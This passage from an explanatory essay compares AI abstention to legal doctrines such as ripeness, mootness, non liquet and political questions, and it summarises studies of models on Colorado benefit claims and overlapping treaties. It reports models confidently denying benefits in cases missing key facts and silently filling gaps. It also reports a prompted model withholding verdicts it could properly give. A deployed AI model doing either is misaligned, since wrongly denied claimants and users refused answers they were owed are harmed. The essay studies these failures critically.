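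The issue in *Abbott* was fit for decision because the FDA's rule was final and both sides agreed that the case turned on a purely legal question, what the statute allowed. Waiting would not have produced any useful facts. It would also have caused the companies considerable hardship, since they had to either destroy their printed stock and replace all their labels and advertisements, or carry on and risk criminal and civil penalties in a business that depends on public trust. The Court held that the case was ripe and sent it back to the appeals court to decide whether the rule was lawful.

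On the same day, in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, the Court found a challenge to a different FDA rule unripe. The rule let the agency suspend certification services for companies that refused inspectors access to their plants and formulas. Nobody yet knew whether or why the FDA would order an inspection. A company that refused one would face only a suspension, which it could promptly challenge.

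The Supreme Court dismissed the law school applicant's case as moot in 1974 because he no longer needed a ruling, even though it had a complete record and had heard full argument. Four years later, the Court had to take up the constitutionality of affirmative action in admissions again, in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke*. The Court makes an exception to mootness for disputes that are likely to recur but always end before an appeal can be completed, which is how it could decide *Roe v. Wade* after the pregnancy was over.

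These doctrines give courts better information, and they also protect the separation of powers by limiting how far judges may supervise the rest of government. Harlan gave both justifications for ripeness, which keeps courts out of "abstract disagreements" and protects agencies from interference before their decisions take effect. Both also apply to standing, but the mifepristone decision rested mainly on the separation of powers. No amount of medical evidence about the drug would have given the doctors an injury. Mootness has the least to do with how much a court knows. The fitness half of the ripeness test is the closest parallel to a model that lacks facts.

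### The Colorado experiment

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify files that contain too little information to support a verdict. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them the materials it uses to train the officials who decide unemployment claims. They used these to write 250 questions, most of them about whether a worker qualifies for benefits. In 139 (56%), they left out one to four legally necessary facts, so the correct output was "inconclusive". The rest contained all the facts needed for a verdict.

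The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents. Each received the same Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance. The researchers first used a standard prompt, then gave three of the systems an enhanced prompt that told them to check each legal requirement and to output "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. The table gives the share of correct outputs, including those of SPEC, the researchers' own checklist method.

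| System | Complete cases | Incomplete cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| NotebookLM, standard prompt | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.5, enhanced prompt | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 3, enhanced prompt | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT 5.2, enhanced prompt | 68% | 90% | 80% |
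| SPEC (using Sonnet 4.5) | 89% | 89% | 89% |

With the standard prompt, the four systems averaged 15% on incomplete cases. A program that output "inconclusive" for every question would have scored 56% overall, better than any of them. Sonnet 4.5 classified the worker as ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. This in effect placed an unstated burden of proof on the worker.

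The standard prompt probably accounts for part of this result. In it, the researchers asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that the system could withhold one. But better instructions did not fully solve the problem. The enhanced prompt raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but its score on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it withheld verdicts it could properly have given. Gemini 3 lost only two points on complete cases and Sonnet 4.5 gained six, but both still gave verdicts in many incomplete cases. The researchers also tried five established techniques for improving a model's reasoning, such as having several copies of the model debate. With these, GPT 5.2 got 49% to 64% of incomplete cases right. Adding instructions to look for gaps raised that range to 84% to 96% but lowered accuracy on complete cases to between 50% and 74%.

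### How SPEC looks for gaps

SPEC stands for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. Its purpose is to find what Afane and colleagues call the information gap, *G*. Let *q* be the description of a case, *F* the facts stated in it, and *R* the set of requirements that the law imposes. Then

*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *r* is not satisfied by the facts *F* in *q*}

and the system should give a verdict only if *G* is empty. Read literally, the formula has a flaw. If the facts show that a worker plainly fails a requirement, that requirement is "not satisfied", so the case has a gap and the system should abstain. SPEC got 90% of the clearly ineligible cases right, so it evidently does not work this way in practice. A better definition would count a requirement as a gap only when the facts leave it open.

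The method breaks the task into steps, and a planning model writes fresh instructions for each case.

1. A retrieval step copies out the relevant passages of statutes, guidance and case law, without drawing conclusions.
2. One agent (a model with its own instructions) turns these passages into a checklist of requirements and factors to consider.
3. Another agent compares the checklist with the facts. It marks each item as satisfied, with a quotation from the file, or unaddressed, and judges whether each unaddressed item could change the outcome.
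4. A supervising agent reviews these marks and can overturn them. If no critical gap remains, SPEC gives a verdict. Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive" and lists the facts it needs.

SPEC treats a stated fact as true unless another stated fact contradicts it. It does not assume that something didn't happen just because no one mentioned it. If the worker and the employer disagree on a point that decides the case, SPEC counts the disagreement as a missing fact. The separate supervisor made the most difference. When the researchers merged it with the fact-checking agent, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70%.

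In one example case, an employer cut a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, saying the cut was permanent and due to budget constraints. The worker quit within a week of the cut taking effect. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. The worker qualifies for benefits on this ground only if the cut was unreasonable and they objected to it and did not accept the new terms. According to vLex's *Entitlement to Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, Colorado's labour department judges reasonableness partly by the state of the economy, the employer's finances, whether the cut applied to all similar workers, and whether other workers agreed to it.

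The file shows a 29% pay cut, to $7 below the bottom of the local range. It mentions "budget constraints", which gives some information about the employer's finances, but it has nothing about other workers. The worker quit within a week, which suggests that they rejected the new rate, though the file does not record an objection. SPEC's rules treat the missing factors as gaps, so the output would probably be "inconclusive", with a request to find out whether the worker objected and whether colleagues took the same cut.

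A human adjudicator could reasonably disagree. One who thought a cut of this size unreasonable in any case would not need to know what the worker's colleagues had accepted. If the worker had agreed to the new rate in writing, the claim would fail on that ground, and the employer's finances would not matter. A fact is worth waiting for only if it could change the verdict, and deciding whether it could takes legal judgement that a checklist cannot fully replace.

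The study has other limits. It covers one area of law in one state, and all the models it tested date from 2025. The researchers made cases incomplete by removing facts, whereas real files are more often vague or contradictory. They did not test what happens when an adjudicator can go back and forth with the system. They also suggest that SPEC's advantage would be larger in real use, because human adjudicators in a related trial sought more facts in 87% of claims. That holds for the standard prompts but not for GPT 5.2 with the enhanced prompt. If 87% of cases were incomplete and accuracy rates stayed the same, GPT 5.2 with that prompt would score about 87% overall and SPEC about 89%, so SPEC's lead would shrink from nine points to two.

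### Asking a question or abstaining

An answer of "inconclusive" is of little use to someone who does not know what is missing. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that people without lawyers often leave out material facts because they do not know which facts matter legally. They also cite research in which language models silently filled in omitted facts 41.1% of the time. In the pay-cut case, the model can identify that it needs to know whether the worker objected, and the worker may remember, so asking is much better than declining.

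Whether to ask a question depends on the penalty for asking and the chance that the reply will settle the case. Suppose, as in the wage-claim example, that the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for abstaining. The model gives a 70% probability that the worker qualifies, so answering now has an expected penalty of 3 and abstaining is better. Asking a question adds a penalty of 1 for the delay and trouble. If the reply has an 80% chance of settling the case, and the model abstains otherwise, the expected penalty is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4, so asking is best. If the chance is only 30%, the expected penalty is 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4, so the model should abstain at once. In general, when abstaining is better than guessing, a question is worth asking if its penalty is less than the penalty for abstaining multiplied by the chance that the reply will settle the case.

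Models are not very good at choosing questions, so a model that asks one has not necessarily identified what it needs. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, which tests models on logic and mathematics problems with a missing piece of information. Models picked the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete versions. In MediQ, a simulation of medical consultations, prompting models to ask questions made them 11% less accurate than when they gave a diagnosis immediately.

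Courts can also postpone one issue while the rest of a case continues. In *Cahoo*, the companies argued that three plaintiffs could not sue because they had not listed their claims when they filed for bankruptcy. In 2020 the judge had too little information about when those claims had arisen, so he denied the motion to dismiss and left the issue for later. In 2021, with a fuller record, he let the claims proceed. A model could likewise answer the parts of a question for which it has enough facts and list the facts needed for the rest.

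### When waiting is costly

A person who has lost a job may need benefits to pay this month's rent. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) notes that people wrongly denied benefits by a state can go months without payment. An "inconclusive" result that leaves someone unpaid for just as long does similar damage, even if it is well founded.

Chow's rule can account for the harm of delay through the penalty for abstaining. If delay raises that penalty from 2 to 4, and the penalty for an error stays at 10, the confidence needed to answer falls from 0.8 to 0.6. But a developer usually sets one penalty for everybody, whereas the hardship test requires the court to consider how waiting would affect the parties before it. Two workers with identical files could need different responses if one has savings and the other faces eviction.

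In *Abbott*, fitness and hardship both favoured a decision, and in *Toilet Goods* both favoured waiting. Cases are harder when important facts are missing and delay is harmful. A provisional answer can help because it can be corrected before most of the harm is done. Suppose the model is 60% sure that a worker qualifies. A final verdict has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If a reversible payment has a loss of only 3 when wrong, its expected loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is less than the loss from abstaining. This goes further than *Abbott*, where the Court used hardship as a reason to hear the case, not to guess at the result. A closer judicial parallel is a stay, an order that suspends a rule while the court considers it. Harlan noted that the companies could have asked for one.

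A provisional answer should name the fact that could reverse it and lean towards the less harmful mistake. If someone describes sudden chest pain to a chatbot, "call an ambulance now" is a better first response than six questions about their medical history. A benefits agency also has to decide in advance what happens if it reverses a provisional decision. A provisional payment would not help a worker if the agency later demanded it back with a penalty like Michigan's, of four times the amount.

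### Endless requests for more facts

An adjudicator can always think of another question, but gathering facts for an unemployment claim can take weeks, and each further round delays the decision. The 87% figure comes from a trial in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), in which eight Colorado adjudicators drafted questions for 200 past claims, sometimes with help from a language model. The claims all involved workers who had quit, so the figure may not hold for layoffs, which often need no follow-up.

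The researchers had worried that the tool would make it too easy to send unnecessary questions. Adjudicators did not follow up more often with it, but their questionnaires grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, and reviewers did not find them better overall. The exception was two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them spot new topics. They asked more questions with it, and reviewers strongly preferred the results. The overall increase was small, but in the trial a human decided what to send. A model that decides for itself when it has enough information could do worse, as GPT 5.2 did on Colorado's complete cases.

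Legal rules can end the search for missing facts. In one Colorado case on FindLaw, the appeals court rejected an employer's argument that the state could not award benefits for worsened working conditions without first gathering evidence about similar workers at other local firms. The burden of proof also lets a court reach a verdict on an incomplete record. A model has no such rule unless its developers supply one. They could require it to state, each time it asks for a fact, how the possible replies would change its answer, and to stop asking when no reply would change it. They would still have to decide what happens to a worker who cannot supply a fact that matters, such as one whose former employer has closed and left no records.

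## Declining because the question has no settled answer

The chatbot that abstained on a town library's opening year had little evidence for any answer. Suppose the library began lending books from a church hall in 1906 and moved into its own building in 1908. A historian who knows both dates may also be unable to name one year, because nothing determines whether "opened" refers to the first loan or to the building. The historian's problem is indeterminacy rather than ignorance, because the facts and the governing rules together do not fix an answer. Both may reply "I can't say", but further research would help only the chatbot.

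A court declares a non liquet when it declines to decide because the question has no settled answer. Such declarations are so rare that lawyers still disagree about whether the most famous example was one.

### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". There was no lawsuit to decide. Some states urged the judges to decline, arguing partly that the question was abstract and that answering it might draw them into making law. Thirteen of the fourteen judges voted to answer it.

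In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges first looked for rules specific to nuclear weapons. They found no treaty or custom that authorised the weapons and, by eleven votes to three, none that banned them completely. Treaties restricted testing, possession and deployment, but states had never agreed on a general ban like those on biological and chemical weapons. A custom becomes law only if states follow it because they believe they must, and states disagreed about whether fifty years without nuclear attacks showed that belief.

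The judges then turned to the general law of armed conflict, which forbids attacking civilians, using weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and causing soldiers needless suffering. They thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules. But they also recognised every state's right to defend itself when its survival is at stake, and noted that an appreciable number of states had long relied on nuclear deterrence.

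The International Court of Justice concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict. But given the law as it stood and the facts available, the Court could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful for a state in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing both findings, and it passed on the casting vote of the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. The judges also found unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Bedjaoui hoped that the opinion would prompt states to correct the law's imperfections themselves.

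### Higgins's dissent

The British judge Rosalyn Higgins voted against the paragraph. Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, called its second half a non liquet and found it inconsistent with the Court's earlier decision to answer the question. The Court had declined questions before over propriety or procedural defects, but never because the law was deficient. She did not think the law was deficient here, because self-defence and the law of armed conflict are both well developed, and judges routinely work out what broad principles mean in a particular situation.

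Her main argument was that when rules of international law conflict, as they often do, a judge has to decide which one applies in the circumstances and explain why. States may not use force, for example, but they may use it in self-defence, and they must keep their treaties but may end them on certain grounds. Higgins outlined how the Court could have done this for nuclear weapons, by weighing the suffering they cause against military necessity. An attack that caused massive civilian casualties could pass that test only if a state's survival, or the prevention of vast suffering among its people, depended on it and no other method would work.

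She also objected that by declining to rule, the Court had left open the possibility that a nuclear attack could violate the law of armed conflict and still be lawful, which even the nuclear states had not claimed.

Quane (2014) notes in *Silence in International Law* that scholars disagree sharply over whether the paragraph was a non liquet. In *The Issue of Lacunae in International Law and Non Liquet Revisited*, Morita (2017) accepts the label but attributes the non liquet to missing facts. On this reading, the judges could not weigh a weapon's harm against the necessity of using it because the case involved no actual use. Higgins had already rejected this reading because the Court also cited the state of the law. Still, missing facts may partly explain the outcome in this standard example of indeterminacy.

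### Lauterpacht and Stone on whether law is complete

Lawyers had debated much of this in the 1950s. Hersch Lauterpacht, then a judge of the same court, held that international law is complete and that courts may therefore never declare a non liquet. By complete, he meant that judges can always derive an answer from broader principles, even when no specific rule covers the situation.

Quane sets out Lauterpacht's three grounds for rejecting non liquet. First, the Court's statute requires it to apply "general principles of law" as well as treaties and custom, and Lauterpacht counted completeness among those principles. Second, a claimant in a lawsuit who can't point to a supporting rule loses, so the court can always give a verdict. Third, tribunals had consistently rejected non liquet, even though international judges have stronger temptations to declare one than national judges do.

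Morita describes how tribunals have filled gaps in the law. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in Washington State, and the arbitrators knew of no international ruling on air pollution. They borrowed from US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states, and concluded that no country may let fumes from its territory seriously injure another. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the Court found that Albania should have warned British warships about a minefield. The relevant treaty applied only in wartime, so the Court based the duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity".

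The legal scholar Julius Stone replied in 1959 that more than one principle can often be stretched to cover a new situation, and he called choosing one "a law-creating choice". The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators, for example, might have started from a country's freedom to run industry on its own soil and reached the opposite result. Stone agreed that no tribunal had squarely declared a non liquet in more than 150 years of arbitration. But that record is weak evidence that the law always contained an answer, because tribunals that made up their answers would have left the same record.

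The French scholar Prosper Weil answered that developing the law is part of a judge's job. Lauterpacht argued that states that submit a dispute to a court consent to having it resolved by some legal principle. That argument is much weaker for an advisory opinion, which has no parties to consent and no claimant who could lose. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin, who voted with Bedjaoui in 1996, relied on this difference when he argued that judges whose only task is to state the law should report a gap and not fill it. Most legal questions that people ask a chatbot are closer to a request for an advisory opinion than to a lawsuit.

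The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later defended a stronger view than Lauterpacht's. He argued that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, the one that follows from the principles that best fit and justify the legal system as a whole. If he is right, a judge who finds no answer has usually missed one and should keep looking. But his view provides no test that would show everyone which answer is right, and able judges who accept it could still disagree indefinitely. Developers who agree with Dworkin would therefore still have to decide what a model should output when nobody can demonstrate the answer.

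### The duty to decide

National judges usually have to rule even when the law is unsettled. Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces Article 4 of the French Civil Code as it stood in 1803. Under it, a judge who refuses to rule on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or inadequate may be prosecuted for denial of justice. Two neighbours disputing a wall need a ruling and cannot wait for the legislature to act.

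Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the code's drafters, explained how judges could meet such a duty in *Discours préliminaire du premier projet de Code civil* (1801). He wrote that they should follow a clear law, study an obscure one more deeply, and turn to custom or fairness where there is none. This gives judges considerable power to make law. Ricou (2015), in *Le silence au service de la production juridictionnelle du droit*, argues that the legislature's silence legitimises that power in France. The *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) grants such power more explicitly. A court that finds neither a statute nor a custom must apply the rule that it would make as legislator, following established doctrine and case law.

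A default rule makes the duty to decide easier to carry out. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, Turkey had prosecuted a French officer over a collision on the high seas. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The International Court's predecessor sided with Turkey, because restrictions on a state's independence "cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers usually take this to mean that international law allows whatever it does not forbid. This default determines who loses when judges find no rule, just as the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing. The opposite default would also close every gap, but Morita points out that it would have made the first satellite launch illegal.

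Stone noted that this default may have the same practical effect as a non liquet, because the claimant gets nothing either way. Another criticism is that it hides differences between cases. In 2010 the Court found that Kosovo's declaration of independence accorded with international law because nothing prohibited it. Judge Bruno Simma objected that this reasoning treats merely tolerated conduct the same as desirable conduct, and overlooks the possibility that the law is deliberately neutral.

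The default did not settle the nuclear question either. Judge Gilbert Guillaume applied it and concluded that if the law gives no guidance in extreme self-defence, states may do as they think fit. Bedjaoui insisted that nobody should read the opinion as opening the way to lawful use of nuclear weapons. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer thought the difficulty lay in a conflict between principles of equal rank. The default does not help to rank them, because it is designed for cases in which there is no rule.

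The main reason for requiring judges to decide is that a decision ends the dispute. A French judge who chooses between two plausible readings of a statute does this, and the losing side knows whom to appeal to. The reason does not apply to a chatbot giving legal information, because its choice between the readings does not end a dispute. The other reading remains as plausible as before, and the user may never learn that it exists.

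### Three outputs for conflicting treaties

*When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, 2026) studies this problem in the law on marine genetic resources, meaning useful genetic material from sea life. Three treaties overlap here: the Convention on Biological Diversity, its Nagoya Protocol, and a newer agreement (BBNJ) on areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. The paper uses a database of 377 expert-annotated provisions. Each entry records who holds a duty, right or other legal position, and which other party it affects.

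Four language models had to find the provisions relevant to 15 legal questions, each about a particular set of facts. The best model found only 53% of the relevant provisions (a recall of 0.53), and 77% of the provisions it returned were relevant (a precision of 0.77). Many of the missed provisions concerned benefit sharing, where several conditions overlap and the treaties interact in the most complicated ways.

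Nanda and colleagues propose that a legal system of this kind should have three types of output. They illustrate the three types with a research group that uses an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect samples inside and outside a coastal state's waters. The group publishes the genetic data, and a company later uses it to develop a product.

- A determinate answer, where the provisions agree. The BBNJ agreement clearly requires notification before the samples are collected, and publicly accessible storage of the data.
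- Competing obligations, where they do not. The Nagoya Protocol requires users of traditional knowledge to share the benefits with the community that holds it, but does not cover knowledge about resources from beyond national jurisdiction. The BBNJ agreement covers those areas but leaves its relationship to the Nagoya rule unresolved. The system would present both sets of obligations and flag the conflict.
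- Acknowledged incompleteness, where the system may have missed something. If a provision it found refers to another that it did not find, the system could flag the gap.

In this scheme, competing obligations correspond to indeterminacy, and acknowledged incompleteness corresponds to ignorance. Simply answering "I can't say" does not distinguish the two. Nanda and colleagues argue that this distinction matters most for small island states and Indigenous communities, which often lack lawyers who could find a reading that a chatbot left out.

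The experiment tested only whether models could find provisions, but low recall would also undermine the choice between outputs. Suppose two provisions conflict and a model has an independent 53% chance of finding each. It would find both only 28% of the time. About half the time it would find exactly one, and the question would then look settled. The real figure could be higher or lower because the misses cluster in certain kinds of provision. A system in use cannot calculate its own recall, because that would require an expert's list of everything it should have found. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest presenting every output as a possibly partial set of provisions. That is honest, but a warning on every answer does not help users identify the incomplete ones. The check for missing cross-references is more useful because it flags particular cases.

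Higgins's dissent suggests another objection. Nanda and colleagues treat the indeterminacy as a property of the treaties that better models could not remove. But two provisions can conflict without leaving the law unsettled, because lawyers have ways to resolve such conflicts, for example by letting a specific rule override a general one. A database can show that two duties conflict, but it takes legal reasoning to show that nothing resolves the conflict.

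### A mandatory "Undetermined"

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes subjects such as health, liberty and legal status. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, meaning a justification that the public can inspect and challenge, such as cited records and a computation that others can audit. Otherwise the system must output "Undetermined". The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement counts as true only once somebody has constructed a proof.

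Suppose someone asks whether their visa allows them to work, and a model is 97% confident that it does. The model would answer under the 0.8 confidence threshold from the wage-claim example. Under Jülich's rule, it must output "Undetermined" unless it can also produce, say, the regulation that applies to that visa. If the regulation later changes, the output must change too, even if the model's confidence stays the same.

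Jülich argues for the rule by considering a system that must assert or deny every claim within its scope and always has a sound certificate. Such a system would be a method for settling every question in that scope. If no such method exists, the system must either give some verdicts without a certificate or have a third option besides asserting or denying. Developers can loosen a confidence threshold to get more answers, but no threshold setting will supply a missing certificate.

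The drawback is that the model abstains too often. If it is well calibrated and answers 100 such visa questions without certificates, about 97 of its answers will be right. With a penalty of 10 for an error and 2 for abstaining, answering them all incurs a total penalty of about 30, while abstaining on them all incurs 200. Jülich argues that confident verdicts can do a harm that those penalties leave out. Even when well calibrated, they can damage democratic debate because people come to accept conclusions they cannot check. That is a stronger reason to abstain when millions of voters consult a chatbot about politics than when one person urgently needs to know about a visa.

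### Telling indeterminacy from ignorance

"Undetermined" means only that the system lacks an adequate justification, so the label alone doesn't show whether the question has no settled answer or the system just doesn't know it. Jülich would have the system give a reason each time it abstains, but the system then has to identify the right reason.

The usual confidence signals do little to distinguish a question with no settled answer from one the model lacks the information to answer. Suppose a model is asked the same treaty question ten times and answers "lawful" five times and "unlawful" five times. It may have recalled the treaty incorrectly, or the treaty may support both readings, and the confidence score is 0.5 either way. Developers could give the model the full text and ask again. If the answers now agree, the model was probably missing information. If they remain split, the treaty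 may be indeterminate, but the model may also be reasoning badly or need a second treaty that it wasn't given.

Asking what would make an answer proper can help identify questions with no settled answer, just as it distinguishes the four grounds for declining. If a proper answer would require a new ruling, an amendment or a choice between principles, the question is probably indeterminate. But a language model can make a plausible case that almost any question requires one of these, so the claim needs evidence. Nanda and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 20 leading models still struggled to abstain on unanswerable or badly posed questions.

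Disagreement among experts is the most obvious evidence that a question is open, but it can be ambiguous, as the nuclear case shows. Judges Schwebel, Guillaume and Fleischhauer thought using nuclear weapons could be lawful in extreme circumstances. Judges Weeramantry and Koroma thought it was always unlawful. Judges Higgins and Shahabuddeen thought the Court should have given a definite answer. So at least half of the fourteen judges believed the law could provide an answer, but no answer had a majority. A group can fail to reach a verdict because its members confidently disagree, even if few of them consider the question open. Ten answers sampled from a model can split in the same way.

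### Who certifies that a question is open

The statement "the law is unsettled" is itself a claim about the law, so by Jülich's standard it would need its own certificate. A system can justify "I found no source" with a record of its search, but to justify "the law is unsettled" it would need something like two conflicting rulings that no higher court has reconciled.

In 1996 the judges declared the question open by one casting vote. *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law* (Aznar-Gómez, 1999) calls the result a false non liquet, because the relevant principles existed but the Court did not choose which should take priority. Developers may be similarly tempted to have a chatbot describe a controversial question as open, since a list of views draws fewer complaints than a verdict.

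A chatbot can also mislead people by presenting a settled question as open. American courts have consistently rejected the argument that the federal income tax is unconstitutional, but a web search finds plenty of pages that support it. A system that only counted views could report that the question is still in dispute, and a user who relied on it could end up in court. The weight of each view depends on who holds it and whether a higher authority has rejected it. Someone has to decide in advance how to weigh views, as the experts who annotated the treaty provisions did, and update the results when a new ruling settles a question.

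Often a system can report who disagrees instead of certifying anything. For example, it could say that seven of the fourteen judges in 1996 voted that the Court could not reach a definite conclusion on using nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, and that among the others, some thought the weapons were sometimes lawful and some thought they never were. A user can check that statement, and it is true whether or not Dworkin was right about hard cases.

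A person who has to act may need more than an account of the disagreement. The company with the new product cannot wait for governments to work out how the treaties fit together. A system could look for a course that is safe on either reading, such as sharing benefits with the Indigenous community even though the law may not require it. That would cost the company money but reduce the risk of a breach. If the treaties imposed duties that the company could not both meet, no such course would exist, and the system could only describe the risk of breaching each treaty.

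## Declining because someone else should decide

A judge can have all the facts and a firm view of the answer and still decline to rule because the decision belongs to someone else. American federal courts do this under the political question doctrine, which leaves some questions to Congress, the president or the states.

Walter Nixon, a federal judge in Mississippi, went to prison for lying to a grand jury but refused to resign and kept collecting his salary. The House of Representatives impeached him. A committee of senators heard the evidence and reported it to the full Senate, which removed him from office. Nixon then sued, arguing that the Constitution requires the whole Senate to "try" an impeachment.

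In 1993 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the Senate had properly tried Walter Nixon, a federal judge it had removed from office. The Court's opinion, reprinted in Oregon State University's *Political Question Doctrine*, relies on a clause giving the Senate the "sole Power to try all Impeachments". Chief Justice William Rehnquist took "sole" to mean that no court shares the power. He also reasoned that impeachment is Congress's only check on judges, so judges who reviewed it would have the final say over their own discipline. Justice David Souter agreed with the result but thought a court might have to intervene if the Senate convicted someone by tossing a coin.

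### The six factors in *Baker v. Carr*

Courts usually start from a list Justice William Brennan wrote in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee was still electing its legislature from districts it had drawn in 1901. Since then the number of eligible voters had grown from 487,380 to 2,092,891, and many of them had moved, so a vote in some counties counted for much more than a vote in others. A lower court dismissed the voters' lawsuit because it concerned the distribution of political strength.

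Brennan collected six features from older cases, any one of which can make a question political. They fall into three groups.

| Group | Feature, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Constitutional assignment | The Constitution's text gives the issue to another branch of government |
| Workable standards | Judges have no legal standard they could find and apply |
| Workable standards | Judges would first have to make a policy choice that is not theirs to make |
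| Prudence | A ruling would show a lack of respect for another branch |
| Prudence | There is an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made |
| Prudence | Several branches giving different answers could cause embarrassment |

Brennan found none of these in Tennessee's case. The question was not one for Congress or the president, and courts already knew how to apply the constitutional guarantee of equal protection that the voters invoked. The Court voted six to two to send the case back for trial. Brennan stressed that the doctrine covers "political questions", not "political cases", so a court may not dismiss a lawsuit merely because it has political consequences.

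The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Political Question Doctrine* that the six factors mix constitutional and prudential considerations and that there is no precise test. In Nixon's case, the Court quoted only the first two factors. A judge can defend those by pointing to a text or to the absence of a legal standard, but to apply the prudential factors, a judge must predict how other people will react.

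### Partisan maps in *Rucho v. Common Cause*

In 2016 North Carolina's Republican legislators drew a map designed to win their party 10 of the state's 13 seats in Congress. One of them said he proposed a 10–3 split because he did not think 11–2 was possible. Maryland's Democrats had redrawn a district to take a seat from the Republicans. Voters in both states sued, and in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering (Oregon State University, *Voting Rights*).

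Chief Justice John Roberts gave reasons from all three groups, though most of his opinion concerned standards. On assignment, Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court finds partisan gerrymandering claims are beyond jurisdiction* reports that he wrote that the Constitution's drafters knew about this kind of electoral mischief and gave districting to state legislatures, with Congress as a check. On prudence, he worried about drawing unelected judges into repeated partisan fights.

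Judges cannot say that a map is unfair, Roberts argued, without first choosing a meaning of fairness, and the law does not supply one. Suppose a party has 55% of the vote in a state with ten districts. Proportional representation would give it five or six seats. But if its voters are spread evenly across the state, a map drawn with no regard to party would give it all ten. Even a judge who settled on one of these baselines would have to say how far a legislature may depart from it, since the Court accepts that legislators may take some account of party. (It does decide cases about racial gerrymanders, because sorting voters by race is suspect from the start.)

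Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, replied that lower courts had already found a workable standard. They asked whether the legislators' main purpose was to entrench their party, whether the map substantially did so, and whether the state had a legitimate explanation. They compared the map with what the state's own criteria would produce without the partisan aim. In North Carolina, an expert had a computer draw 3,000 maps using those criteria, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the actual map. Kagan also thought it useless to leave the remedy to legislators who owed their seats to such maps.

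A judge who uses the simulations does not have to decide whether proportional results are fairer, which answers much of Roberts's argument about baselines. The simulations are less helpful for setting a limit on how partisan a map can be. North Carolina's map was an extreme outlier, but a judge would still need a rule for a map more partisan than 80% of the alternatives. Courts set limits like this elsewhere. The Supreme Court, for example, generally treats population differences of under 10% between state legislative districts as minor.

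A critic of both opinions noted in Public Discourse (2019) that Roberts's argument from assignment has a gap. The constitutional clause he relied on lets Congress regulate congressional elections but gives it no power over districts for state legislatures, which the ruling also covers. The critic also faulted Kagan for writing of a general "constitutional injury" without identifying which provision the maps violated.

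The ruling left state courts free to act under their own constitutions. North Carolina's supreme court struck down a partisan map in 2022. The next year, after an election changed its majority, the same court reversed itself and held that such claims were not for judges to decide.

### Jerusalem passports in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*

In 2002 Congress passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department would not follow it, because its policy was to take no position on who owns the city. Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem, and his parents sued on his behalf. According to Chan Robles' *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, the appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognise foreign governments and that courts cannot review how the president uses it.

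The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Roberts wrote that the courts had the authority to decide the case. They had to determine only whether Congress's law was constitutional, not what Jerusalem's status was. That is ordinary work for judges, even when the law concerns foreign policy.

The appeals court had declined to reach the merits because of the government's best argument on the merits, that the president has exclusive power over recognition. Whether the president has that power was the legal question in dispute. When the case came back in 2015, the Supreme Court held that the president does have it and struck down the law. Zivotofsky lost either way, but the second loss came with a ruling on the limits of Congress's power that both branches could rely on.

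Together, *Rucho* and *Zivotofsky* suggest that when a question may be someone else's to decide, it is useful to identify the smallest part of it that is. For example, a chatbot can explain the American passport rules on Jerusalem without taking a position on whose city it is.

### Authority, competence and trust

Judges who decline a political question may be relying on any of three justifications, and they often run them together.

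The simplest reason to decline is that someone else has the authority to decide. The Constitution gives the Senate the power to try impeachments, and the Senate would keep that power even if judges were better at it. New evidence or better methods would not make it proper for a court to rule.

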